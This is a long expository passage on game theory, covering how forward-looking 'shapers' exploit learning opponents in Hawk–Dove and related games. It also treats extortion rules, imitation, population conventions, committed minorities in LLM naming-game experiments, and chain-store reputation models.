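An owner that either fights or yields has two actions, so its shaper cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value. That value is 2, the largest payoff in the game, so the limit adds no restriction beyond the payoffs themselves. A shaper that reaches it has taken the resource. Long-horizon shapers in Chicken come close to this limit, with scores such as 3.91 out of a possible 4 for M-FOS and 2.98 out of 3 for ShapeLLM.

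A no-regret owner's average payoff cannot stay below 0 in the long run, because always playing Dove never earns less than 0. The owner can lose the 2 per contest that the convention gave it, but no shaper can keep it in damaging fights forever. The no-regret standard compares the learner's payoff with what it could have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, not the moves the opponent would have made if the learner had held its ground.

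A stronger guarantee does not necessarily make learning the right choice either. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) asked when two no-swap-regret learners would both be content to go on learning. In almost all games, this requires a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which neither side randomises. Hawk–Dove has two, one for each convention, but that is not enough. Each learner could secure 2 per contest by committing to Hawk while the other went on learning. Both would already have to be earning at least 2 for neither to be tempted, but their payoffs never add up to more than 2.

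Suppose the two sides exchange roles regularly and choose at the outset whether to learn or commit. If both learn and settle on the ownership convention, each averages 1. If only one commits, it gets 2 and the learner gets 0. If both commit, each gets −1. These are the payoffs of the original Hawk–Dove game, with committing as Hawk and learning as Dove.

### A shaper that does not know the owner

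Deng and colleagues assume that the shaper knows the learner's payoffs, but an intruder may not know how much an owner values its territory. An owner that values its territory at more than the cost of a fight will never learn to yield, so an intruder committed to Hawk would lose 1 per contest indefinitely.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that a shaper that does not know the learner's payoffs cannot always reach its Stackelberg value. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the shaper uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of them. The learner can do this because it can meet the no-regret standard without revealing its payoffs.

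The shaper can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues solved one case in which the learner has two actions and every update improves its payoff against the shaper's current behaviour, and another in which the learner has more actions and the shaper knows its step sizes and the form of its update rule. In both, the shaper experiments to estimate the learner's payoffs and then commits, leaving a margin for error in the estimate.

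The two-action case applies to a naive owner, so an intruder can test it with sustained aggression. If the owner fights less often in response, its incentive to fight must be negative, and the intruder knows that persistence will work. If the owner fights more often, the intruder can stop being aggressive. An owner whose behaviour revealed its incentives less readily would be safer from this test.

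Experiments also take time. Brown and colleagues showed that a shaper can find its Stackelberg strategy against any no-regret learner if it could do so by asking the learner for its best replies. They also showed that the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of questions. In one family of games, the search takes a manageable time against any no-swap-regret learner but exponentially long against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so a new test may have to outweigh all earlier ones before the shaper can learn anything from the learner's behaviour.

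### How hard the best plan is to compute

Even a shaper that knows everything about the learner has to find a good sequence of moves. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, shows that when the learner follows the replicator dynamic, finding the shaper's best total reward, even approximately, is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently for all games unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when the shaper must keep to one fixed mixture of actions. In the proof, the learner has four actions for every link in a network, and one could use a good plan to work out the size of the network's largest group of mutually connected points.

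*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends an earlier hardness result for multiplicative weights to a broad class of mean-based learners. Against these learners, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best deterministic sequence of moves, even if the method may randomise. Constant-sum games are much easier, because the shaper does nearly as well as possible by playing its best reply to the learner's current behaviour in every round.

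These results offer an owner little protection, because the hard games have many actions and Hawk–Dove has two. Overman proved that in rank-one games with two actions on each side, at least one of the best plans against the replicator dynamic changes action at most once. A game is rank-one if the table of the two players' combined payoffs has a particularly simple structure. Hawk–Dove becomes rank-one if we subtract 2 from the learner's payoffs whenever the shaper plays Dove. This doesn't affect how the learner learns, because it lowers the payoffs of both its actions equally.

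Overman gives an example of a game in which the shaper benefits from changing strategy partway through. One of the shaper's actions trains the learner but earns nothing, and the other earns a reward only when a trained learner responds. If the learning rate times the length of the game is 4, the shaper does best by training for the first fifth of the game. This plan averages 0.55 per unit of time over the whole game, compared with 0.50 for the best fixed mixture of the two actions.

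An intruder doesn't have to divide its time in this way, because playing Hawk both trains the owner to yield and wins the prize when the owner yields. In the running example, Overman's result implies that the intruder's best plan is to play either Hawk throughout or Dove throughout. Against a replicator owner that starts at 95% Hawk and has a learning rate of 1, Hawk throughout is better if the game lasts longer than about four contests.

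### Several learners at once

*Playing against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that the shaper's guarantee can fail when the shaper faces two learners who are also playing against each other. In one counterexample, the learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two arrangements. The shaper earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and cannot influence which one they choose. Its Stackelberg value, on the most favourable definition, is 1. But the learners can settle on the second arrangement and stay there without regret, so the shaper gets 0.

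Similarly, when two neighbours contest a territory, either the ownership convention or its reverse can satisfy them as learners. A third party that profits from only one of these conventions therefore cannot count on the neighbours adopting it.

D'Andrea replaced the benchmark with one based on correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on a shared pattern or signal, and no player gains by swapping one of their own actions for another. The ownership convention is one example, where ownership is the signal. If each learner avoids regret about such swaps, the shaper can secure nearly the payoff it would get by committing first and then facing the learners' correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

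A shaper may also have a new way to gain when it plays against several learners. With one learner, the no-regret algorithms that give a shaper no reason to change its strategy over time are exactly the no-swap-regret algorithms. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that this protection can fail when several learners each use such an algorithm independently. They designed algorithms that restore it, but the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also showed that no efficient algorithms can restore it in all games, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria.

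Even this protection would not let an owner keep the resource. It removes the benefit of changing strategy over time, but an intruder in Hawk–Dove wins by playing the same action in every contest.

### Rules that fix the relation between two payoffs

A player can also influence a learner with a fixed rule that responds to the learner's moves. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force a chosen linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Under an extortionate rule, the user's gain over the payoff from mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. The opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the user's even more.

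*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) shows which relations a player can enforce in any repeated game with finitely many actions. One of its examples is Hawk–Dove with V = 2 and C = 4. A player can enforce a relation if it has one way of playing that never puts it behind the target and another that never puts it ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then moves between the two to correct earlier deviations. The player needs to remember only its opponent's last action and the probabilities with which it chose its own last action. A longer memory does not let it enforce any more relations.

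In Hawk–Dove, two players that always fight get −1 each, so −1 is the natural baseline for extortion. Suppose the enforcer wants its gain over −1 to be χ times the opponent's:

enforcer's payoff + 1 = χ · (opponent's payoff + 1)

Playing Dove never puts the enforcer ahead of this target when χ is at least 1. When the enforcer plays Hawk against a Dove, it gains 3 and the opponent gains 1, so it falls behind the target if χ is above 3, and multiples larger than 3 are therefore impossible. The table applies Dimou and McAvoy's conditions to the running example. The last column gives the lowest probability of another contest at which the enforcer can hold the relation.

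| χ | Enforcer, if the opponent always yields | Opponent | Chance of another contest needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the enforcer plays Hawk every time. The strongest possible extortion in this game is therefore the same unconditional commitment that gave the Stackelberg value, and it requires no memory or future contests.

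In an endless game, a player can enforce χ = 2 with a rule that depends only on the previous contest. The enforcer fights if the opponent fought last time. If the opponent yielded, the enforcer yields with probability 0.6 if it also yielded last time, and with probability 0.2 if it fought. Against an opponent that always yields, the enforcer yields in a third of contests in the long run. It never yields more often than that against any opponent, so Dove remains the better action even for a naive learner that considers only the current contest. If two players both use this rule, they will fight forever once they have fought each other, and each will get −1 per contest.

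Against a learning owner, a shaper earns more by always playing Hawk than by using these milder forms of extortion. A more elaborate threat cannot push the opponent's payoff any lower. Dimou and McAvoy proved that the lowest payoff an enforcer can hold its opponent to is the one the opponent could guarantee itself, which is 0 in this game.

Tit-for-tat, in the first row of the table, is more useful to the player facing a shaper. In an endless game, it enforces equal payoffs by copying the opponent's last move. A shaper facing it can earn at most 1 per contest in the long run, by sharing the prize or taking turns. Tit-for-tat enforces this limit without estimating payoffs or predicting the shaper's moves.

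### Learners that copy whoever earns more

Imitation can protect a learner in much the same way. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) starts from an experiment in which people played a market game against computers running different learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied the action of whoever had earned more in the previous round.

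Duersch and colleagues then asked how far ahead of such an imitator an opponent could get if it knew the rule, never made mistakes and had unlimited patience. In any symmetric two-player, two-action game, the opponent's lead cannot exceed the largest payoff gap possible in a single round, however long they play. An opponent can build an unlimited lead only in games that contain a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, where it can always choose the action that beats the one the imitator has just copied.

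In Hawk–Dove, a shaper outscores an imitator only when it plays Hawk against Dove, and the imitator then copies Hawk. A strict imitator, which changes its action only when its opponent has earned more, will keep playing Hawk. In later rounds, the shaper earns the same as the imitator if it plays Hawk and less if it plays Dove, so the shaper's total lead in the running example can never exceed 2.

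*When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) extends the result to a wider class of rules that includes tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player returns to Dove only after the shaper has played Dove against its Hawk, giving back the lead. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the analysis to a class of symmetric games with more than two players.

The difference from a no-regret learner is large. The table gives the shaper's best long-run plan against each kind of learner and the average payoffs that result:

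| Learner | Shaper's best plan | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret, in either role | always Hawk | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | always Dove, or take turns | 1 | 1 |
| Strict imitator that starts with Hawk | always Dove | 0 | 2 |
| Strict imitator that starts with Dove | always Dove | 1 | 1 |

An imitating owner that starts with Hawk never gives up the resource. When an intruder attacks, both get −1, so the owner sees nobody earning more than itself and keeps playing Hawk. A shaper that understands this will yield from the start.

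But the protection depends on the shaper understanding the rule and caring about its own payoff. If the intruder fights regardless, the imitator fights back forever and averages −1, when yielding would have given it 0. Duersch and colleagues call imitation unbeatable because no opponent can earn much more than the imitator does, but both sides can still do badly.

Imitation is also hard to reconcile with the ownership convention. An imitating intruder that begins by respecting the convention gets 0 while the owner gets 2, so it copies Hawk and fights from the second contest onwards. If the owner is also a strict imitator, it keeps playing Hawk because it has never earned less than the intruder, and the two fight in every later contest. Two tit-for-tat players that started with one playing Hawk and the other Dove would swap actions each time and average 1 each without fighting, but a pair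 that started with a fight would never stop.

A far-sighted owner facing an imitating intruder does best to share the prize from the first contest, before the intruder has seen Hawk succeed. The intruder then earns 1 per contest instead of the 0 it would get by following the convention, and the owner earns 1 instead of 2. The no-regret learner avoids fights but loses its territory to a determined intruder, while the imitator keeps its territory and also contests everyone else's.

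Natural selection can favour aggression for a similar reason when few individuals compete. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if its user never earns less than the opponent. In Hawk–Dove without an ownership cue, Hawk is insuperable however costly fights are. In a population of two, earning more than the opponent means earning more than everyone else, so selection favours Hawk. In larger populations, the losses Hawks inflict on each other matter more than their advantage over any one rival. For a prize of 3 and a fight cost of 10, Chalub and Souza calculated that a single Hawk is more likely to take over a small population than chance alone would predict, but this advantage disappears in populations of more than 13.

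## One forward-looking agent in a large population

An owner that rarely meets the same intruder twice learns from what intruders do on average. Its incentive to play Hawk is still (V − xC)/2, but x is now the share of intruders it meets who challenge. Owners keep playing Hawk while that share is below V/C, which is one half in the running example.

If N agents meet at random and cannot tell each other apart, a single agent that always challenges makes up 1/(N − 1) of each owner's intruders:

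| Agents in the population | Share of intruders who challenge | Owner's incentive to play Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | −1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 33% | +0.33 |
| 11 | 10% | +0.80 |
| 101 | 1% | +0.98 |

A lone challenger can make owners yield only if N − 1 is less than C/V, so in the running example this works only in a population of two. A higher C/V allows a larger population. In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, C is a hundred times V, so one agent that always challenges would be enough in a population of up to 100, though it would get −99 from every fight.

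Patience doesn't help a challenger below the threshold. The intruder who wore down a single owner recovered its losses because the owner's incentive to fight stayed negative. In a larger population, the other intruders keep yielding, so the owner's incentive to fight stays positive however long the challenger persists. The challenger earns 2 as an owner and −1 as an intruder, for an average of 0.5, compared with 1 if it followed the convention.

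An agent that alternates between the roles also would gain nothing from replacing the ownership convention with its reverse, since it averages a payoff of 1 under either. Only an agent that is an intruder more often than an owner would benefit.

A larger group of challengers can pass the threshold, but the result depends on what they do as owners. In a population of 24, twelve challengers are enough to make the naive owners yield. If the twelve also yield as owners, naive intruders find that most owners back down, and everyone ends up following the reversed convention. If the twelve fight in both roles, naive intruders meet resistance in about half of their contests. With slightly more of these Hawks, naive intruders do best to keep yielding, so the naive agents play Dove in both roles. When half of a large population always fights and the other half always yields, everyone averages a payoff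 of 0.5, the same as in a population without an ownership cue.

### When owners recognise individuals

Suppose that each owner learns a separate probability of playing Hawk against each opponent it knows. The other intruders' deference no longer protects the owner from the shaper, because only the shaper's x affects how the owner learns to play against it. Each pair is again playing the two-player game, and the shaper can lower the owners' probabilities of playing Hawk against it one owner at a time.

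The shaper takes much longer to recover its losses in a population. Against a single owner that starts at 95% Hawk, it needed about 36 contests. With 24 agents paired at random and roles assigned by chance, the shaper is the intruder against any given agent once every 46 rounds on average. Recovering the losses therefore takes about 1,650 rounds, and the shaper needs a discount factor of about 0.999 per round instead of 0.95 per contest. It also has to take such losses against each of the 23 other agents in the population.

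If the shaper does all this, it eventually takes the prize in every contest and averages 2. The others yield to it but still respect ownership among themselves. Each of them gets nothing in the one contest in 23 that is against the shaper and averages 1 in the rest, or 0.96 overall. Once owners have learned to yield to the shaper, there are no fights.

The convention is in more danger if other agents copy the shaper. Suppose a share m of the population consists of recognised aggressors, who fight in both roles and never back down, while the rest yield to them and respect ownership among themselves. An aggressor then averages 2 − 3m and a respecter 1 − m, leaving out the cost of becoming known as an aggressor:

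| Aggressors in the population | Aggressor's average | Respecter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Copying is worthwhile until the aggressive share of the population reaches one half, or V/C in general. This is the same as the share of Hawks at equilibrium in the game without a cue, and the average payoff returns to that game's 0.5. A quarter of contests are now fights between two aggressors, and only a quarter are between two agents who still follow the convention.

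Whether other agents copy the shaper depends on how they learn. A naive intruder doesn't, because the owners it meets still fight it. An imitator that compares its payoff with the shaper's would copy the shaper, and another long-horizon shaper could find the same plan on its own.

Imperfect recognition can spread the aggression even among naive learners. Suppose that owners confuse the shaper with some harmless agents that look like it. They will yield to the whole group if the shaper makes up more than V/C of it. If C is ten times V, for example, the shaper could be one of nine. The eight harmless agents then gain an incentive to play Hawk, because owners yield to them too. Anonymity protects owners when it mixes the shaper with enough peaceful intruders to keep its share below V/C.

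Experiments with a long-horizon shaper and several naive learners have used only a few players. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Khan and colleagues' SHAPER to games with three to five players. One was Snowdrift, a relative of Chicken in which players on a blocked road can share the work of shovelling. A player who leaves the work to others still benefits, but if nobody shovels, everyone does badly.

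SHAPER exploited its co-players in all the three-player games and had mixed success with more players. In Snowdrift it scored far above the naive learners, and adding more shapers raised the total payoff because they could more easily settle on a naive learner to do the shovelling. In two-player Chicken, by contrast, shapers collided almost constantly. One reason may be that Souly and colleagues trained their shapers together in fixed groups, while the tournament's shapers had practised only against naive learners. Snowdrift also lets players leave the shovelling to a third player, which is impossible in two-player Chicken.

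All the players in these games interact in every round, so each naive learner always faces the shaper. The decline in SHAPER's success with more players therefore does not directly measure how much a shaper's influence is diluted when agents meet in random pairs.

### Two hundred thousand learners

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* does use random pairs. Yann Bouteiller, Karthik Soma and Giovanni Beltrame simulated 200,000 agents, each with its own policy, which it updated by either ordinary policy gradient or LOLA. At every step, they shuffled the agents into pairs to play a single game, and each agent took one learning step against its opponent's policy. Agents had no memory of past opponents and no information about who came first.

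The first version of Bouteiller and colleagues' paper, from October 2024, used the running example's payoffs. Before simulating the population, they trained each policy against a copy of itself. The naive policy settled at 50% Hawk, the mixed equilibrium, and the LOLA policy settled at 73%. The LOLA result is another case of what Letcher and colleagues called arrogance. Each copy earns about −0.06 per contest but would earn 0.27 if it alone switched to Dove.

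The formula for the LOLA rule predicts the 73%. With the anticipating term restored, as in this simulation, the push toward Hawk has the sign of (1 − 2y) + 8ηx[y(1 − y)]². That was for a policy with one adjustable parameter. These agents have two, a preference for Hawk and a preference for Dove, and a softmax function turns the difference between them into probabilities. A learning step raises one preference and lowers the other by the same amount, so the difference moves twice as far. This doubles the second part of the formula. In self-play x and y are the same number, p, and the policy comes to rest where

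1 − 2p + 16η · p³(1 − p)² = 0

With η = 1, the solution is p = 0.728. The simulation used a rate of 1 throughout, so the formula and the experiment agree.

A later version of the paper gives 70% for self-play. Its long Hawk–Dove runs use a payoff of −2 for a fight instead of −1, and the same calculation with that payoff gives 70.2%. The larger loss from fighting lowers the mixed equilibrium from one half to one third but hardly changes where LOLA settles.

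In LOLA self-play, the look-ahead rate η changes the resting point. The formula gives 53% Hawk for η = 0.1 and 92% for η = 10. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* describes the learning rate as affecting only the speed of the dynamics, which cannot be right for the look-ahead rate.

The full populations behaved differently from the single policies. With either learning rule, the population separated into agents that nearly always played Hawk and agents that nearly always played Dove. Its average policy settled at the mixed equilibrium, which is an even split between Hawk and Dove with the running example's payoffs. LOLA agents moved toward pure strategies faster at first, but their population took longer to reach a stable average. Even after 10,000 steps, it was unclear whether every agent would settle on a pure strategy.

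The formula may explain why the arrogance disappeared from the average. Foresight adds 16x[y(1 − y)]² to an agent's push toward Hawk, where y is its opponent's probability of playing Hawk. At the start, when everyone is near 50%, this adds a strong push of about 0.5. Once opponents play one of their two actions 95% of the time, it adds at most 0.04, because a single learning step can hardly change them. The agents then respond almost entirely to the naive term, which is zero when half the population plays Hawk. The factor x could also explain why LOLA agents separated faster, since it gives the largest push to agents that already favour Hawk.

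Bouteiller and colleagues also mixed LOLA agents with naive learners. Both final groups, the Hawks and the Doves, were half LOLA agents and half naive ones, although the researchers had expected that the LOLA agents might become the Hawks. One-step foresight therefore gave no visible advantage in winning the prize, at least when opponents were anonymous and changed at every step.

In a third result from the same simulation, foresight helps agents reach an outcome they all want. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who choose the stag together get s each, one who chooses it alone gets 0, and anyone who chooses the hare gets 1. Bouteiller and colleagues started the agents near an even mix of the two choices. With s = 1.8, a naive agent then expects 0.9 from the stag and 1 from the hare, so a naive population ends up hunting hares. A LOLA agent also expects its own cooperation to encourage its partner's,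 which changes its push toward the stag from −0.1 to +0.08, and a population of LOLA agents ends up hunting stags.

In mixed populations, the LOLA agents led everyone to choose the stag when they made up more than 86% of the population. The required share fell as s rose and reached zero at s = 2, where the two choices are equally good against an even mix. A small forward-looking minority could lead the other agents only if those agents were already close to choosing the stag. An ownership convention is a harder case because the agents want different outcomes.

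In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of this work, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) conclude that LOLA learners delay cooperative outcomes in Hawk–Dove. The evidence supports this, since populations of LOLA learners reached the same average as populations of naive learners, but later.

The simulation has limited bearing on ownership, because its agents could not condition their behaviour on a role. Roles can affect how people play the game. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* had participants play Hawk–Dove continuously for two minutes at a time. When they all belonged to one population, play converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same people were divided into two populations and each was matched with members of the other, play moved clearly towards the two sides behaving differently, even though the payoffs were unchanged. The even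 split among 200,000 learners is expected without a cue, and it doesn't show that LOLA agents would break an ownership convention once they had one.

Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the mixed average to random matching. They expect that every pair would have ended with one Hawk and one Dove if each agent had kept the same partner throughout.

### When one contrary move spreads

The threshold calculation assumes that a challenger influences only the owners it meets. But those owners later meet other agents, whose behaviour they may change in turn. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, studied this possibility by adding one rational player to a large population of learners. The learners follow a version of fictitious play, in which each assumes that future opponents will behave as its past opponents did and chooses its best reply. Because each learner's behaviour becomes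 part of its opponents' experience, a change can spread by contagion. Ellison found that the rational player therefore sometimes has a reason to give up immediate payoff.

In a simplified example, agents choose between conventions A and B. Two agents who follow A get 3 each, two who follow B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. A is the better choice for an agent that expects more than a quarter of its opponents to follow A. Each learner remembers its last three opponents.

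Everyone begins with B, except for one patient agent that always plays A. Its first partner has now seen A in one of three meetings, which is more than a quarter, so the partner plays A for the next three rounds. In each of those rounds the partner meets another agent, who then also plays A for three rounds. The number of A players roughly doubles each round at first, and reaches about 600 after ten rounds if the population is large enough that they rarely meet each other. In a population of a thousand, the patient agent gives up about 1 unit per round for roughly a dozen rounds and gains 2 per round after that.

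A lone B player cannot reverse the change. A learner that has met one B player and two A players still does better with A. It would switch only after meeting the B player three times in a row.

Convention A has this advantage because it is risk-dominant, meaning it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to follow either convention. A learner needs a smaller share of contrary experience to adopt A than to abandon it. This is why Ellison's dynamics favour risk-dominant outcomes in two-player, two-action games.

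Ownership and its reverse do not differ in this way. In the running example, an agent that takes each role half the time earns these averages:

| | Opponent follows ownership | Opponent follows the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse | 0 | 1 |

Each convention is the better choice only when more than half of the others follow it, so neither risk-dominates. This holds for any V and C, as long as both roles value the prize equally. A learner that remembers three opponents would have to meet two followers of the other convention before it switched, and a lone agent in a large population has almost no chance of making that happen. Ellison's result therefore does not predict which convention will prevail.

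The two conventions are no longer tied if owners value the resource more than intruders do. Suppose the prize is worth 3 to an owner and 2 to an intruder, and the cost of losing a fight is still 4. Players then average 1.5 each when both follow ownership, 1 when both follow the reverse, and 0.25 when they follow different conventions. Following ownership is better for anyone who expects more than 37.5% of the others to follow it, so ownership is risk-dominant. In such a population, a patient agent would find it easier to restore ownership than to abolish it.

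Faster or deeper reasoning by everyone does not obviously change this. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton let players differ in how many steps they reason about each other. Short-run behaviour was very sensitive to these differences. In the long run, outcomes that were risk-dominant in a generalised sense emerged whenever a game had them, however deeply the players reasoned. This result also leaves open which ownership convention emerges when values are equal.

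### Clever agents in a population that follows history

Contagion requires a patient agent that accepts losses. A simpler kind of foresight involves no losses, because the agent only predicts how others are about to adjust. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) gives this ability to some agents in a model by the economist Peyton Young. Young's agents divide a resource by making demands, and each plays its best reply to a record of recent play. The clever agents assume that the other side will do this, so they play the best reply to that best reply.

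Cleverness was an advantage in some cases. But if all agents were equally well informed about past play, it did not change the long-run outcome. As random mistakes became rare, the population still settled on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

In the running example, under a settled convention, past owners have played Hawk and past intruders have played Dove. A clever intruder predicts that the owner will respond to this record by playing Hawk, so it plays Dove. A clever owner predicts that the intruder will play Dove, so it plays Hawk. Both make the same choice as an ordinary agent in their role.

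Looking ahead does make a difference when the record is disorderly. Suppose that owners have recently fought 70% of the time and intruders 60%. An ordinary agent in either role would now play Dove, because its opponents have been fighting more than half the time. A clever intruder predicts that the owner will play Dove, so it plays Hawk. It gets 2 against an ordinary owner, but −1 against a clever owner, who has made the same prediction about the intruder and also plays Hawk. If only a few agents were clever, most of them would meet ordinary opponents and win. As their share grew, they would fight each other more often.

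Unlike a shaper, the clever agent takes the other side's next move as given, so it has no reason to fight a settled owner in the hope of changing the owner's behavior. In a population of such agents, a convention is at risk only after something else has disturbed it.

### Committed minorities

A small group of agents that refuse to follow a convention can provide that disturbance. Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which two agents meet, each chooses a name, and both gain if they choose the same one. Over many random meetings, the population settles on one name. They then add a committed minority that always uses a different name and record how large it must be to convert everyone else. A laboratory experiment with people found that a minority of about 25% was enough, while theoretical models give figures between 10% and 40%.

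Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with language models. In most experiments, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. If both chose the same name, each gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. The prompt listed both players' choices and the points from the agent's last five interactions, but it did not mention the wider population. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they adapted only through this short memory. All four models tested reached a shared convention, and populations of up to 200 agents could do so.

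In their tipping experiments, Ashery and colleagues used two names. All agents began by agreeing on one name, with memories full of successful interactions, and the researchers then added agents committed to the other. For most models, they counted the convention as overturned if 95% of recent interactions succeeded within 30 rounds per agent.

The share of committed agents needed to replace a name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% figure comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, tested in populations of 48 with a memory of three interactions, so it corresponds to a single committed agent. The 67% figure comes from Llama-2-70b-Chat. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the two conventions was so weak that the agents abandoned it even when none of them were committed to the other.

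The wide range reflects a bias that developed as the agents interacted. When Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose between the two names, they showed no clear preference. After a few meetings, the agents' responses to successes and failures favoured one name. A small minority could overturn the weaker name, but much larger groups failed to overturn the stronger one. The single agent in 48 therefore succeeded where the population was already biased towards the name it promoted.

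*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reported a similar run at the human threshold of 25%. Six committed agents in a population of 24 completely replaced an established name after 162 interactions, and each agent took part in about 13 or 14 of these on average. The committed agents never switched, so every failed meeting with one of them gave the other agent a reason to change.

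These percentages seem much too low for the payoffs. With equal rewards for either name, an agent should switch only when more than half of its opponents use the new one, which is also the threshold for owners in the running example. Short memory can account for much of the difference. Suppose that each learner simply follows the majority of its last few opponents, and that a committed minority uses the contrary convention in both roles. The share it needs, in a large population that meets at random, is then:

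| Opponents remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| Very many | 50% |

With a memory of five and a committed minority of 25%, about 10% of the other agents have met at least three committed agents in their last five meetings. They switch, which raises the share following the new convention to 33%. More agents then see a majority for it, and the share climbs to 40%, 49% and 61% in the next three rounds. An agent with a long memory would have seen a share close to 25% and would not have switched.

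This calculation also applies to owners and intruders if the committed agents follow the reversed convention, yielding as owners and fighting as intruders. Owners with short memories are then much easier to convert than the V/C threshold suggests. If the committed agents fight in both roles instead, a minority of 25% does not tip the population, because the other intruders see no examples of owners who yield. An aggressor that wants everyone to abandon ownership therefore has to yield when it is the owner.

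A committed agent in these experiments follows a fixed rule and doesn't plan. In the naming game it would have no selfish reason to hold out, since each mismatch leaves it 150 points worse off than a match and both names give the same payoff in the end. In an ownership contest, an agent that is usually the intruder would have such a reason, because the reversed convention gives it a higher payoff. Whether holding out was worthwhile would depend on how many others did the same, and each of them would prefer the rest to do the fighting.

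The majority also has less to lose by switching in the naming game, because an agent that adopts the new name loses nothing once others have adopted it too, while an owner in the Hawk–Dove game that learns to yield gives up a prize worth 2. None of these experiments tested whether language models would abandon a convention that favoured them.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions against relying on language models to simulate societies, because assessments have found their social behaviour inconsistent and biased. It also reviews evidence that the size of the minority needed to tip a convention depends on who meets whom. Who a lone shaper meets may matter more than the size of the population. A shaper that can choose its opponents can visit one anonymous owner so often that it accounts for more than half of that owner's contests,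 and the owner then learns to yield to everyone.

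## When foresight protects the owner

A naive owner eventually gives way to a persistent intruder, but a far-sighted owner also considers what intruders learn from each contest. If the owner yields, the same intruder has a reason to return, and so does any other that learns of it. If the owner fights, it loses 1 now but may keep the prize, worth 2, in many later contests. Economists developed this argument for firms that want to keep competitors out of a market, and their models apply to an owner and its intruders with almost no changes.

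### The chain-store game

In the chain-store game, an established firm faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. Each decides whether to enter the market, and if it does, the firm either fights it or makes room. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, of an MIT course on game theory, gives the payoffs in a general form. The running example is a special case, provided that the intruder moves first and the owner then responds:

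| | Owner | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder stays away | 2 | 0 |
| Intruder challenges, owner fights | −1 | −1 |
| Intruder challenges, owner yields | 0 | 2 |

Suppose exactly 1,000 intruders will come, and everyone knows the owner cares only about its payoffs. In the last contest the owner has no later intruders to deter, so it yields to a challenge. The 999th intruder knows that the last contest will go this way whatever happens now, so it expects the owner to yield too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier contest, so the owner loses the prize 1,000 times. Economists call this a paradox because it seems unreasonable. If the owner had fought the first 100 intruders, the next one would be rash to expect it to yield.

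In 1982, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (David Kreps and Robert Wilson) and *Predation, Reputation and Entry Deterrence* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts) resolved the paradox by adding a little doubt. Suppose intruders think there is one chance in 1,000 that the owner is a stubborn type that fights every challenge. An owner that isn't stubborn can now gain by fighting too, because yielding once would prove that it isn't stubborn, and every later intruder would challenge it.

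In the running example, an intruder gains 2 if the owner yields and loses 1 if it fights, so it stays away when it thinks a fight is more than two-thirds likely. In the last contest only a stubborn owner would fight, so the intruder stays away only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the owner is stubborn. One contest earlier, an ordinary owner would sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so a belief of (2/3)², or 44%, is enough to deter the intruder. With k contests left the required belief is (2/3)^k, which is below one in 1,000 once k reaches 18. The first 983 intruders therefore foresee that the owner would fight and stay away, and the owner averages at least 1.97 per contest.

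### What a patient owner can count on

This result depends on the kind of doubt intruders have. As Wolitzky notes, a small chance that the firm always makes room for competitors would change nothing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general theorem. A long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the full history. The opponents may suspect the long-lived player of many kinds of stubbornness, as long as they give some probability to the kind that always plays its best commitment. As the player becomes more patient, the least it can earn in any equilibrium approaches the payoff from that commitment, which for an owner in Hawk–Dove is the Stackelberg value of 2.

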